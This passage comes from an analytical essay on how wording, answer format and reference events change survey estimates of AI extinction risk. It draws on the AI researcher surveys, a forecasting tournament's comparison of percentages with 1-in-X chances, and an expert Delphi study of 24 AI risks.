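| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |

Extinction because humans can't control AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so a coherent researcher would not give it a higher probability than extinction from AI advances in general. But the mean and median were both higher for loss of control. If every researcher were coherent, this could only result from chance differences between the groups.

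The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 5.5 points, based on the standard deviations that Grace and colleagues report. The 2022 survey, with about 150 people per version, also found medians of 5% and 10%.

The difference suggests that some researchers would have given a higher probability if asked the narrower question instead of the wider one. It doesn't show that any particular researcher was incoherent, because nobody saw both questions. Someone who gave 10% for loss of control might have given 15% for AI advances in general.

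Mentioning loss of control may have reminded respondents of one way extinction could happen, as in the unpacking effect. Some researchers may also have misread the question as "if humans can't control advanced AI, how probable is extinction?" That probability can coherently be higher than the overall probability of extinction. Asking respondents to explain the question in their own words would help distinguish these explanations. AI Impacts did have test respondents think aloud while developing the survey.

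The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only a fifth. The change in the median makes the effect look larger than it was. Hardly anyone gave a probability between 5% and 10%, so the median doubled when the share of answers at 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%.

Adding the 100-year limit changed more answers but left the median at 5%. The share of researchers giving at least 10% fell by six percentage points, but it was already below half, so the median didn't change. The mean fell by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. A small drop would make sense if researchers think the danger is greatest when machines first outperform people, because their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that this would be possible by 2047, well within the limit. But the drop would also be small if researchers barely noticed the limit.

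AI Impacts uses the inclusion rule to combine the three versions. It argues that if some researchers put the risk within 100 years at 5% or more, and others put the risk from loss of control at 5% or more, then the group as a whole must put the total risk at 5% or more. By the same reasoning, the median of 10% for loss of control implies a total of at least 10%, but the researchers who were asked for the total gave a median of 5%. It is still reasonable to claim that the median is at least 5%, because all three versions support that. The survey can't show whether 5% or 10% better summarizes researchers' views.

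### The same risk on a list of five outcomes

Nearly all respondents also answered a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

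These answers are surprisingly low. Their mean was little more than half the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment through AI advances, even though extremely bad outcomes should include extinction. Respondents were also asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should, if anything, raise the probability of an AI catastrophe.

The tendency to give each possibility an equal share could produce a difference this large. Suppose 24% of researchers had no idea and did this, answering 50% on a question about one event and 20% for each item on a list of five. If the others averaged 5.5% on both questions, the means would be 16.2% and 9.0%, as in the survey. Another possible explanation is that some researchers think humanity could lose power permanently without the outcome being extremely bad.

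The same people answered both questions, and Grace and colleagues have made the anonymised data public, so researchers could compare each person's answers. Anyone who gave 20% to extinction or disempowerment and 2% to an extremely bad outcome would seem inconsistent, although the two descriptions don't match closely enough to prove it.

The list question also shows that a median can stay the same while the distribution of answers changes. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

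Some changes in wording have no visible effect. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave half the respondents an extra example of such research, on reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Wording and format had larger effects on forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the probability that a milestone, such as high-level machine intelligence, would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. They asked the other half how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

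The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away in the group asked for probabilities at fixed years, and 17 years away in the group asked for years at fixed probabilities. The two formats should give the same date if researchers have settled views, since someone who gives a 50% chance to "within 20 years" should also answer "20 years" when asked when the chance reaches 50%.

This 17-year difference is larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the combined forecast moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Those surveys were fourteen months apart, and ChatGPT launched between them. The change over time still seems real, because even the 34-year answer is sooner than the 2022 combined forecast of 37 years. Asking about fixed years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so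 they give both equal weight.

Ali Abbas, David Budescu and colleagues compared the two approaches in a laboratory experiment in 2008. Participants judged uncertain quantities by comparing them with a probability wheel. One method kept the value of the quantity fixed and varied the probability on the wheel, while the other kept the probability fixed and varied the value. The fixed-value method was slightly more accurate and precise and led to slightly fewer contradictions, and most participants preferred it.

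Fixed values in the laboratory experiment correspond to fixed years in the AI survey, so their advantage gives weak support to the later date. The support is weak because the advantage was slight and the AI researchers typed numbers without a wheel. The experiment also doesn't show whether relative questions are better than absolute ones, since participants compared an event with the wheel in both methods.

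One possible cause of the difference is contraction bias, which led listeners in the loudness experiments to set the values they adjusted too close together. Researchers given fixed years might likewise choose probabilities that rise too slowly, while those given fixed probabilities might choose years that are too close together. This could make the 50% date later with fixed years, but it is only a conjecture.

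Unlike the extinction questions, the timing questions revealed contradictions in individual answers, because each researcher gave three points on a curve. Seven percent of respondents (196 people) at least once gave probabilities that fell as the period got longer. Grace and colleagues treated these answers as errors and removed them, so the published forecasts are more coherent than the original answers.

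### Every task or every occupation

The largest difference in the survey is between two descriptions of machines that outperform people at everything. High-level machine intelligence concerns every *task*. "Full automation of labor" concerns every *occupation*, and means that machines could do each one better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions tell respondents to consider what is feasible, not what anyone will adopt. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. The forecasts put it decades later:

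| 50% date | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Difference | 75 years | 104 years | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, and call the difference a framing effect only to the extent that the two descriptions refer to the same event. They suggest several other explanations:

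- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some of those asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or other setbacks.
- Before the question about full automation, respondents judged when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates back.
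- People may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work.
- Some may have answered when employers would actually replace workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

The method used to calculate the dates may also matter. The 2023 forecast for full automation is 93 years ahead, but in the fixed-years format, the questions about occupations went no further than 50 years. Beyond that, the forecast depends on a curve fitted to each person's three answers. If a researcher gives probabilities of 6%, 11% and 25% for 10, 20 and 50 years, a curve that fits these answers closely reaches 50% after about 120 years. Raising the answers slightly, to 7%, 13% and 30%, shortens this by about 23 years, to about 97 years.

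So the difference of about 70 years can't be attributed to the words "task" and "occupation" alone. A cleaner test would use the same instructions and the same earlier questions in both versions. It could also give some researchers a paired comparison, asking whether high-level machine intelligence or full automation of labor will come first. Anyone who answers "high-level machine intelligence" would have to believe that machines could do every task but still not some occupation.

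### Smaller surveys with higher numbers

Other surveys have produced much higher probabilities than 5%. They differ in whom they asked, what they asked and how people could answer:

| Group | Date | Event in the question | Answer format | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment through AI | Any number | 5% |
| 44 researchers on AI risk | 2021 | A drastically worse future because of too little technical safety research | Any number | 20% |
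| The same 44 | 2021 | A drastically worse future because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | Any number | 30% |
| 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | Percentage | 25% |
| 89 people at a Harvard talk, before it began | March 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment through AI, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | Seven ranges | 40–60% |

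Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, ran the 2021 survey, published as *Existential risk from AI survey results*. Its respondents worked on long-term risks from AI, so most had presumably chosen the subject because they thought it important. The questions also covered more than extinction, because the future could be drastically worse than it might have been even if humanity survives and keeps control. One commenter pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had found notably lower estimates on somewhat similar questions.

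Another survey of AI risk researchers, published by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett in 2021, is even harder to compare with the others because it mainly asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and judge how probable different causes were. An answer of 20% for one cause is a share of the risk, not a probability that the catastrophe will happen.

The 2026 survey of leading figures is more recent, but its median of 25% is not an estimate of AI risk alone. The question did not mention AI, and one respondent was thinking partly of nuclear war. Respondents disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The organisers had invited people to a summit on existential risk and published only the answers of those who agreed to share them. Even in this selected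 group, the middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%.

### Seven ranges at a Harvard talk

The highest median comes from Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They surveyed the audience at a talk by Soares, who has co-written a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They adapted the extinction question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but replaced the blank for a number with seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and over 95%. Each range also had a label in words, from "very unlikely or impossible" to "near certain".

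Like EFSA's scale of verbal categories, this form distinguishes poorly between small probabilities, since it puts everything below 5% into one range. The labels could also lead people to give higher answers. Someone who would write 1% on a blank form might describe extinction through AI as "possible but unlikely", which is the label for 20% to 40%.

Before the talk, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, using the midpoint of each range, and 57% chose a range of 40% or higher. An even spread over the seven options would have given a mean of 50% and the same 57% share. The audience probably didn't choose at random, since 61% picked the same range again after the talk. But widely scattered opinions will average about 50% on this form, so the average alone is weak evidence that people had a reason to believe in a risk of that size.

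After the talk, the median rose to the 60–80% range and the mean to 56.9%. This change is easier to interpret than the probabilities themselves, because the same people used the same form both times. But Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some of them may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. People who knew little about the subject beforehand raised their answers by 12 percentage points on average. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their answers and two lowered them.

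Kestin and Soares list several reasons why their audience might have given higher answers than AI researchers. The audience members chose to attend, came from a different population, and answered after more than two years of further AI progress. They also had to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, and they answered by choosing a range. Because all of these differences occurred together, it's impossible to tell from the surveys how much each one contributed. Measuring the effect of the ranges would require asking one group the same question on the same day, with half choosing a range and half writing a number.

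Repeating a question word for word doesn't remove every difference either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked AI models the general extinction question from the 2023 survey. Their estimate of 10% was twice the researchers' median. But the models also had to answer with numbers between 0 and 1 and add a 90% confidence range, so both the respondents and the response format differed from the survey's.

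Stating the assumptions can at least make answers easier to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026 in which forecasters answered many of the questions under specific scenarios of AI progress. Comparing the answers across scenarios gives a partial estimate of how much rapid progress adds to the risk. The Harvard survey asked only about largely unimpeded development, so it can't show how much the audience thought regulation would help.

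Questions about policy can't replace questions about probability. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could hold that view while putting the probability of catastrophe at 1% or at 50%, depending on how bad they think it would be and how much they value the benefits of AI.

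### Adding comparisons to the experiment

The random assignment in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI shows that direct answers depend on wording. None of the versions of the extinction question asked researchers to compare that risk with another event, so the survey doesn't show whether relative questions would do better. The next survey could include such a version with little extra effort.

Loss of control would be a good first topic for an experiment comparing relative and absolute questions. One group could give a single percentage, as in 2023. A second group could see loss of control and the wider event that includes it on the same page, and give a percentage for each. A third group could see both events and say which is more probable, or that they are equally probable. If the third group rarely called loss of control more probable, the reason might be that seeing the events together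 makes it obvious that one includes the other. The second group would show whether seeing both events improves percentages just as much.

A survey could ask for a ratio judgment, such as the share of total extinction risk from AI that comes from loss of control. The 2023 means imply a share of 120%, which is impossible. Accepting only answers from 0% to 100% would prevent this mistake, but it would also make incoherence impossible to detect. The share might still be useful if researchers gave similar answers under different wordings. An answer of four-fifths would help show where safety work should go, whether the respondent put the total risk at 5% or 0.05%.

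## A forecasting tournament and its test of percentages against 1-in-X chances

A small change of wording raised the AI researchers' median from 5% to 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in a survey of the public alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median probability of human extinction by 2100 fell from 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million when the institute asked for a 1-in-X chance instead of a percentage.

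### Five months of forecasts

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before the launch of ChatGPT. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 169 participants, made up of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, debated their reasons and revised their numbers. The tournament defined extinction as the end of humanity and a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

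The median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 20% chance of catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%. Neither group was a random sample. Commenters under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* point out that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about existential risk.

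The organisers could not reward forecasters today for being right about 2100, so they also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, hoping that those who did this well would understand the arguments on both sides. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's figures to assess whether faster science is worth the danger, reports that the participants who best predicted others' forecasts saw much less risk. The best fifth of superforecasters at this task put the chance of extinction at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. For experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

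Perhaps people who understand their opponents become less worried. But someone with an extreme view who assumes that others share it will also predict their answers badly, whether or not the view is correct. And if the answer format leads a whole group to give inflated numbers, its members can still predict one another's numbers very well.

Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock had warned in *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) that people give tiny probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them, and otherwise tend to ignore them. One of their remedies was logarithmic scoring. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 1 in 1,000, another gives it 1 in a million, and the event happens. On the paper's version of the Brier score, where 2 is the worst possible result, the two forecasters get 1.996 and 1.999996. On the logarithmic score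 they get −6.9 and −13.8, so the second forecaster does clearly worse.

That gives people a reason to report small probabilities carefully, but it doesn't help someone who can't tell whether their belief is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The public survey was meant to address that difficulty.

### The same people, asked again

The institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, an online survey platform, and asked them about the same risks. They answered in percentages, and their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. Both medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

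Karger describes a follow-up in the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). His team suspected that people who write a low percentage often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. They went back to the same group with a list of ten reference events and asked for estimates in the form "a 1-in-X chance". The events included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

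| Event by 2100 | Median, as a percentage | Median, as a 1-in-X chance with reference events | First median divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction through AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The follow-up answers imply that a random baby is more likely to become president than humanity is to die out this century, which is hard to believe. Mammal species typically last roughly a million years, so a typical species has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out in any 78-year period. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, but a 1 in 15 million chance would make us over a thousand times safer, even with nuclear weapons and AI included. The follow-up answers are therefore probably too low, although this doesn't show that 5% was about right.

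The factor of 750,000 also compares two medians, so it doesn't mean that a typical person divided their answer by 750,000. Suppose slightly less than half of the group first gave answers below 5%. If those people and a few others switched to 1 in 15 million or less, the median would fall to that level, even if everyone else kept an answer of 5% or more.

In that case the mean would barely move. If the lower half had averaged 1% and the upper half 20%, the mean would fall from 10.5% to about 10%. The real changes may well have been more widespread, but we can't tell from the two medians. A better summary would include the means and the share of people who lowered their answer by more than some large factor, such as 100.

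### Format, reference events or a second chance

The follow-up changed the number format and added reference events at the same time. These are the four possible combinations, with the results for extinction from any cause:

| | Percentage | 1-in-X |
|---|---|---|
| No reference events | 5% | Not included |
| Ten reference events | Not included | 1 in 15 million |

The format might account for most of the drop. One commenter under the announcement argued that people usually see odds used for unlikely events, such as winning a lottery, and percentages used for events with chances between 5% and 95%, such as elections. To that commenter, 0.1% feels low and 1 in 1,000 feels high, although they are the same probability. If 1 in 1,000 feels high, someone who wants to express a very small risk has to choose a much larger X.

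Another commenter expected the reference events to matter more and proposed a test. One group would see rare events, such as death by lightning, with their chances written as percentages. Another would use the 1-in-X format and see only common events, such as a die landing on five or dying in a car accident (1 in 100 over a lifetime). The reference events would be the stronger influence if the first group gave lower answers, and the format would be if the second group did. Testing all four combinations of format and reference events would also show whether the two influences reinforce each other.

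The order of the questions also complicates the comparison, because everyone gave a percentage first. Someone who answers 5% and then sees the same question again with a list of very rare events may suspect that the researchers found the first answer too high. Randomly assigning each person to only one version would remove that hint.

The institute later tried a list without the rarest events. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several people then chose the lowest number on the list. He suggested that they may be badly miscalibrated, or may just want to say that the risk is very low.

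If the second explanation is right, they were ranking extinction as less likely than anything on the list, and their number depended on which event was at the bottom, as it might on a risk ladder. This counts against the idea that reference events only give people a sense of scale, because someone who has learned the scale and believes the chance is 1 in 15 million should keep that answer when the list stops at a more common event. However, "several people" could still be a small minority.

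### What people mean by 5%

One commenter under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* thinks AI researchers' 5% might also be much lower in another format, given that the public's 5% could become 1 in 15 million. On this view, percentages anchor people to the range from 1 to 99, just as rare reference events anchor them to tiny numbers. The commenter wondered whether AI experts' median of 2% might have been 1 in 50,000 if the question had been asked differently.

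Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers, responds to this kind of worry in the AI Impacts FAQ. She argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%.

This is convincing if people start with a tiny number and round it, but they may instead start with a feeling that something is very unlikely and look for a number to match. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a *New York Times* podcast about the chance that AI causes human extinction. By his account, Khan said she had to be an optimist, and when asked whether that meant zero, answered "maybe like 15%". She may have meant 15%, but it is an odd number for someone who wants to sound reassuring, and rounding a tiny number wouldn't produce it.

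Grace's point about the rest of the distribution is harder to answer. She asks whether 10% means less than 2% if 5% means less than 1%, and what 50% would then mean. On the general extinction question, 47% of the researchers gave at least 10%. If we take those answers at face value, the true median can be tiny only if about 94% of the other 53% of researchers meant a tiny probability.

The mean is even more robust. If every researcher who wrote a number below 10% actually meant zero, the mean would fall from 16.2% to no less than 10.9%. It would be very small only if the format also inflated answers such as 20% and 50%. This is possible, since some people use 50% to mean that they have no idea, but misplaced decimal points wouldn't explain it.

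Grace also notes that, to her knowledge, researchers have seen the drop of nearly six orders of magnitude only once. The institute partly repeated the test with its shorter list, but the same team ran it, again with members of the public. She adds that even if the effect turned out to be common, somebody would still have to show that the lower answers are more reliable. The comparison with other mammals suggests they may not be.

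Her last argument is that researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines give similar or somewhat higher probabilities than those who have thought less. If comparing AI with other rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, she would expect those who have thought more to give lower probabilities. But this compares different people, and those who worry about AI have more reason to think about it. People can also read about AI for years without comparing it with rare events such as lightning strikes. A better test would be to show some of the researchers a list of reference events and ask them again a month later without the list.

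She accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% probably stand for tiny fractions of a percent. This has almost no effect on the median or the mean, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the least worried researchers believe.

### Would forecasters do the same?

Tegan McCaslin, an institute employee commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants. Most of the experts had already formed considered views on these risks, so the way of asking would influence them less. Superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities, so a switch from percentages to odds is less likely to confuse them.

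Another commenter agreed, but pointed out that a drop much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be important. Suppose the new format lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four. For AI extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' median would go from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000. The experts would then be the less worried group, so even a modest difference in how much the format affects each group could reverse their disagreement.

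The superforecasters' answers suggest that percentages didn't confine them to whole numbers. Hadshar reports that their median for extinction through AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million. Their median for 2100 was 0.38%, which is 3,800 times as large. Since they were able to give 0.0001% for 2030, they presumably had some reason for giving a higher figure for 2100. The AI experts' median for 2030 was also well below 1%, at 0.02%.

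But participants had other numbers that could anchor them. The tournament's briefing material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%. Karger also recalls debates in which an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. Because nobody received a briefing with different figures, we can't tell how much these estimates influenced the forecasts. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the list of reference events on experts or superforecasters.

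### Levels and ratios

The public survey also shows that the ratio between two probabilities can change little even when the probabilities themselves change enormously. In percentages, the median was 2% for extinction through AI and 5% for extinction from any cause, a ratio of 40%. In the follow-up, the medians were 1 in 30 million and 1 in 15 million, a ratio of 50%. The probabilities fell by factors of 600,000 and 750,000, while the ratio rose by a factor of only 1.25.

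This is encouraging for relative questions, but a stable ratio may mean little here. If people rate every kind of extinction as slightly less likely than the rarest event on the list, the ratio between any two of their answers will be close to one, whatever they believe. A hundredfold difference between two risks would be stronger evidence if it had stayed the same in both formats.

Comparing experts with superforecasters is another way to see whether ratios are more stable than levels. The medians for extinction by 2100 were:

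| | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.0 |
| AI relative to nuclear war | 5.5 times | 5.1 times | 1.1 |
| AI relative to any cause | 50% | 38% | 1.3 |

The groups disagreed about each risk by a factor of six to eight, but their medians imply almost the same ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk. Such close agreement is partly luck. There were only 14 nuclear experts, so their median of 0.55% was halfway between the seventh and eighth answers. Those answers may have been 0.1% and 1%, which are likely round numbers for experts to write and have a midpoint of exactly 0.55%. If so, one more expert with a lower or higher answer could have moved the median to 0.1% or 1%, and the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk would have been 30 or 3 instead of 5.5.

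The experts' two figures also come from different panels, the 3% from AI experts and the 0.55% from nuclear experts, so it's possible that no expert on either panel would accept a ratio of 5.5.

Even with a single panel, dividing one median by another doesn't give the typical person's ratio. Suppose three people give these answers:

| | AI | Nuclear war | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 3% | 3% | 1 |
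| Second person | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |
| Third person | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Median | 3% | 0.5% | 1 |

The medians for the two risks differ by a factor of 6, but two of the three people consider the risks equal. The institute has released the individual forecasts, so researchers could calculate each participant's ratio and see how much the ratios vary.

The groups agreed much less about ratios for catastrophe. According to Hadshar, superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 4% chance of a nuclear one, so they considered AI about half as likely as nuclear war to kill a tenth of humanity. AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe. For the ratios to match, the expert median for nuclear catastrophe would have to be 22.5%, which is more than the 20% that experts gave to catastrophe from all causes.

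The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe was 60% of their median for a catastrophe from any cause, while the superforecasters' was 24%. These shares differ by a factor of 2.5, slightly more than the factor of 2.2 between the groups' estimates of total risk (20% and 9%). Asking about relative risk would therefore not have revealed any hidden agreement between these groups.

Forecasters can also disagree about the order of the risks. Superforecasters put extinction through engineered pathogens at 0.01%, which makes AI 38 times as probable and nuclear war 7.4 times as probable. A commenter under the announcement compared this with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which were about 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war. Ord's figures make AI only about three times as risky as pathogens, and pathogens about 30 times as risky as nuclear war. His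 estimates should be somewhat higher because they cover any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, but that alone doesn't explain why he ranks pathogens above nuclear war and the superforecasters rank them below it. His probability for nuclear war is closer to the superforecasters' than any of his ratios between risks are to theirs.

The institute found that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats, which is one general reason to expect ratios to vary less than levels. Some participants may write larger numbers for anything alarming. Others may believe that civilisation is fragile, which Karger considers a likely source of the pattern. Ratios largely remove both influences, so they correct the error of inflating every number but also hide a real disagreement about fragility that affects how worried we should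 be.

Whether participants came to agree during the tournament also depends on the scale. Karger says that superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and AI experts' estimates fell from 6% to 3%. The gap between the groups halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the ratio shrank only from 12 to 8, and the gap in log-odds closed by less than a fifth. Karger doesn't put much weight on the change, because participants influenced one another and news about AI may also have moved their estimates.

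A later project brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The worried group gave a 25% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included some disasters short of extinction, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The sceptics' estimate rose 300-fold and the worried group's 1.6-fold. Part of the increase comes from the wider definition, but the comparison suggests that the groups disagree mainly about when AI becomes dangerous, which can't be seen from the 2100 estimates alone.

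The tournament also asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among several threats. Both experts and superforecasters gave the largest share to AI, even though one group thought extinction through AI eight times as probable as the other did. The exception was a question about dividing $50 billion in a world with no existing efforts, where superforecasters in the final survey put nuclear war first. These answers also depend on how much people think the money or researchers would help, so they can't be converted into ratios of probabilities.

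### Tests with known answers

All of these ratios come from people who gave each probability separately, so the tournament doesn't show how participants would have answered a direct question about relative risk. The institute planned to try such a question, and Avital Morris suggested paired comparisons with reference events such as being struck by lightning when she described its future research.

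The researchers planned to check whether forecasters' judgments of tiny probabilities contradict one another, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds, where the researchers know the true probabilities. Simulations have an advantage over questions about lightning because participants can't look up or remember how often the event happens. They would have to work out a small probability from how the simulated world operates, as experts on AI catastrophe have to do in the real one.

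Morris says this matters for policy because some supporters of strict precaution argue that if forecasters can't distinguish 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger one. A reader replied that people probably write 0.001% when they believe 0.000001% more often than the reverse, because they rarely think about chances of one in 100 million.

Readers also suggested showing people the ratios that their percentages imply. Someone who gives 1% to extinction through any biological threat and 0.8% to extinction through natural pandemics would see that they had attributed 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and could then change either number. This might catch many careless answers, though not an error in the overall level of risk.

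By September 2024, Atanasov was leading a large experiment on small and medium probabilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts, but that this result was based on only a few hundred people's answers and might not hold up. He didn't say which ways. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its forthcoming work.

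Some of the tournament's short-term questions have tested small probabilities against real events. Individual participants did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. On such questions, forecasters who habitually answer close to zero score well whether or not they are skilled.

Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, which favours the experts by 3.7 to 1. Superforecasters also gave lower probabilities than experts to the results on three other AI benchmarks. These results are a reason to suspect that superforecasters underestimate how fast AI improves, and perhaps to distrust their low estimates of AI risk a little. But across all resolved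 questions, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

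## Studies that ask AI experts for comparisons

Unlike the 2022 tournament, a few studies have asked experts to make comparisons themselves, for example by picking the worst risks from a list or by judging one risk with and without some advance in AI. These studies show how consistent experts' answers to relative questions are, although none asked which of two catastrophes is more probable.

### Rating 24 risks and choosing three

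*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used both absolute and relative questions in a Delphi study of 272 experts on 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. The experts first answered in September 2025, then saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own in two further rounds.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause in the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The points given to the last level are a direct estimate of the probability of catastrophe. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy, a far lower threshold than extinction. Assuming no new measures against AI risks, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least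 a 10% chance of catastrophe.

In a separate question, each expert chose up to three risks that concerned them most. This is a relative question because the risks compete for three places. If everyone had chosen three at random, each risk would have had about 12.5% of the experts behind it. These are the results for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | Experts who chose it as a top concern |
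|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 21.6% or less |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 21.6% or less |

The rankings by concern and severity partly differ. For example, overreliance on AI ranked 8th by concern but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside the experts' own fields may have seemed more salient to them, or that they cared about harms the severity scale doesn't capture well.

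This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking a relative rather than an absolute question. Experts rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, while all 272 experts could choose any risk as a top concern. Concern is also different from the probability of catastrophe. Someone almost certain that overreliance will do modest harm to many people could reasonably choose it as a top concern and still put few points on "catastrophic".

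Overlap between the risks also affects the two questions differently. The list had separate entries for false information, disinformation campaigns and the loss of a shared reality. An expert who worries about all three may choose only one when asked to compare risks, which splits the votes, but can give each a high probability when asked for probabilities.

Even with the 100 points, the order of the risks depends on whether they are ranked by average severity or by chance of catastrophe. False information ranked fifth by average severity, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones had a lower average severity but a higher chance of catastrophe, about 17%.

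The data are public, so researchers could compare the two answers of the 111 experts who claimed to know about overreliance. That would remove the difference in raters, but not the other problems. A cleaner test would ask the same experts which of two risks is more likely to kill a million people by 2030. Comparing every pair of the 24 risks would take 276 questions, or nearly an hour and a half if the experts answered as quickly as the reactor instructors did.

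The probabilities also can't be added up, because the risks overlap. If the 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the same few events accounted for most of the risks, the overall chance could be as low as 21.5%, the study's highest figure for a single risk. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this overall probability. Asking for it would have allowed a coherence test, because each expert's overall probability should be at least as high as their highest answer for a single risk.

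### Do five levels raise the chance of catastrophe?

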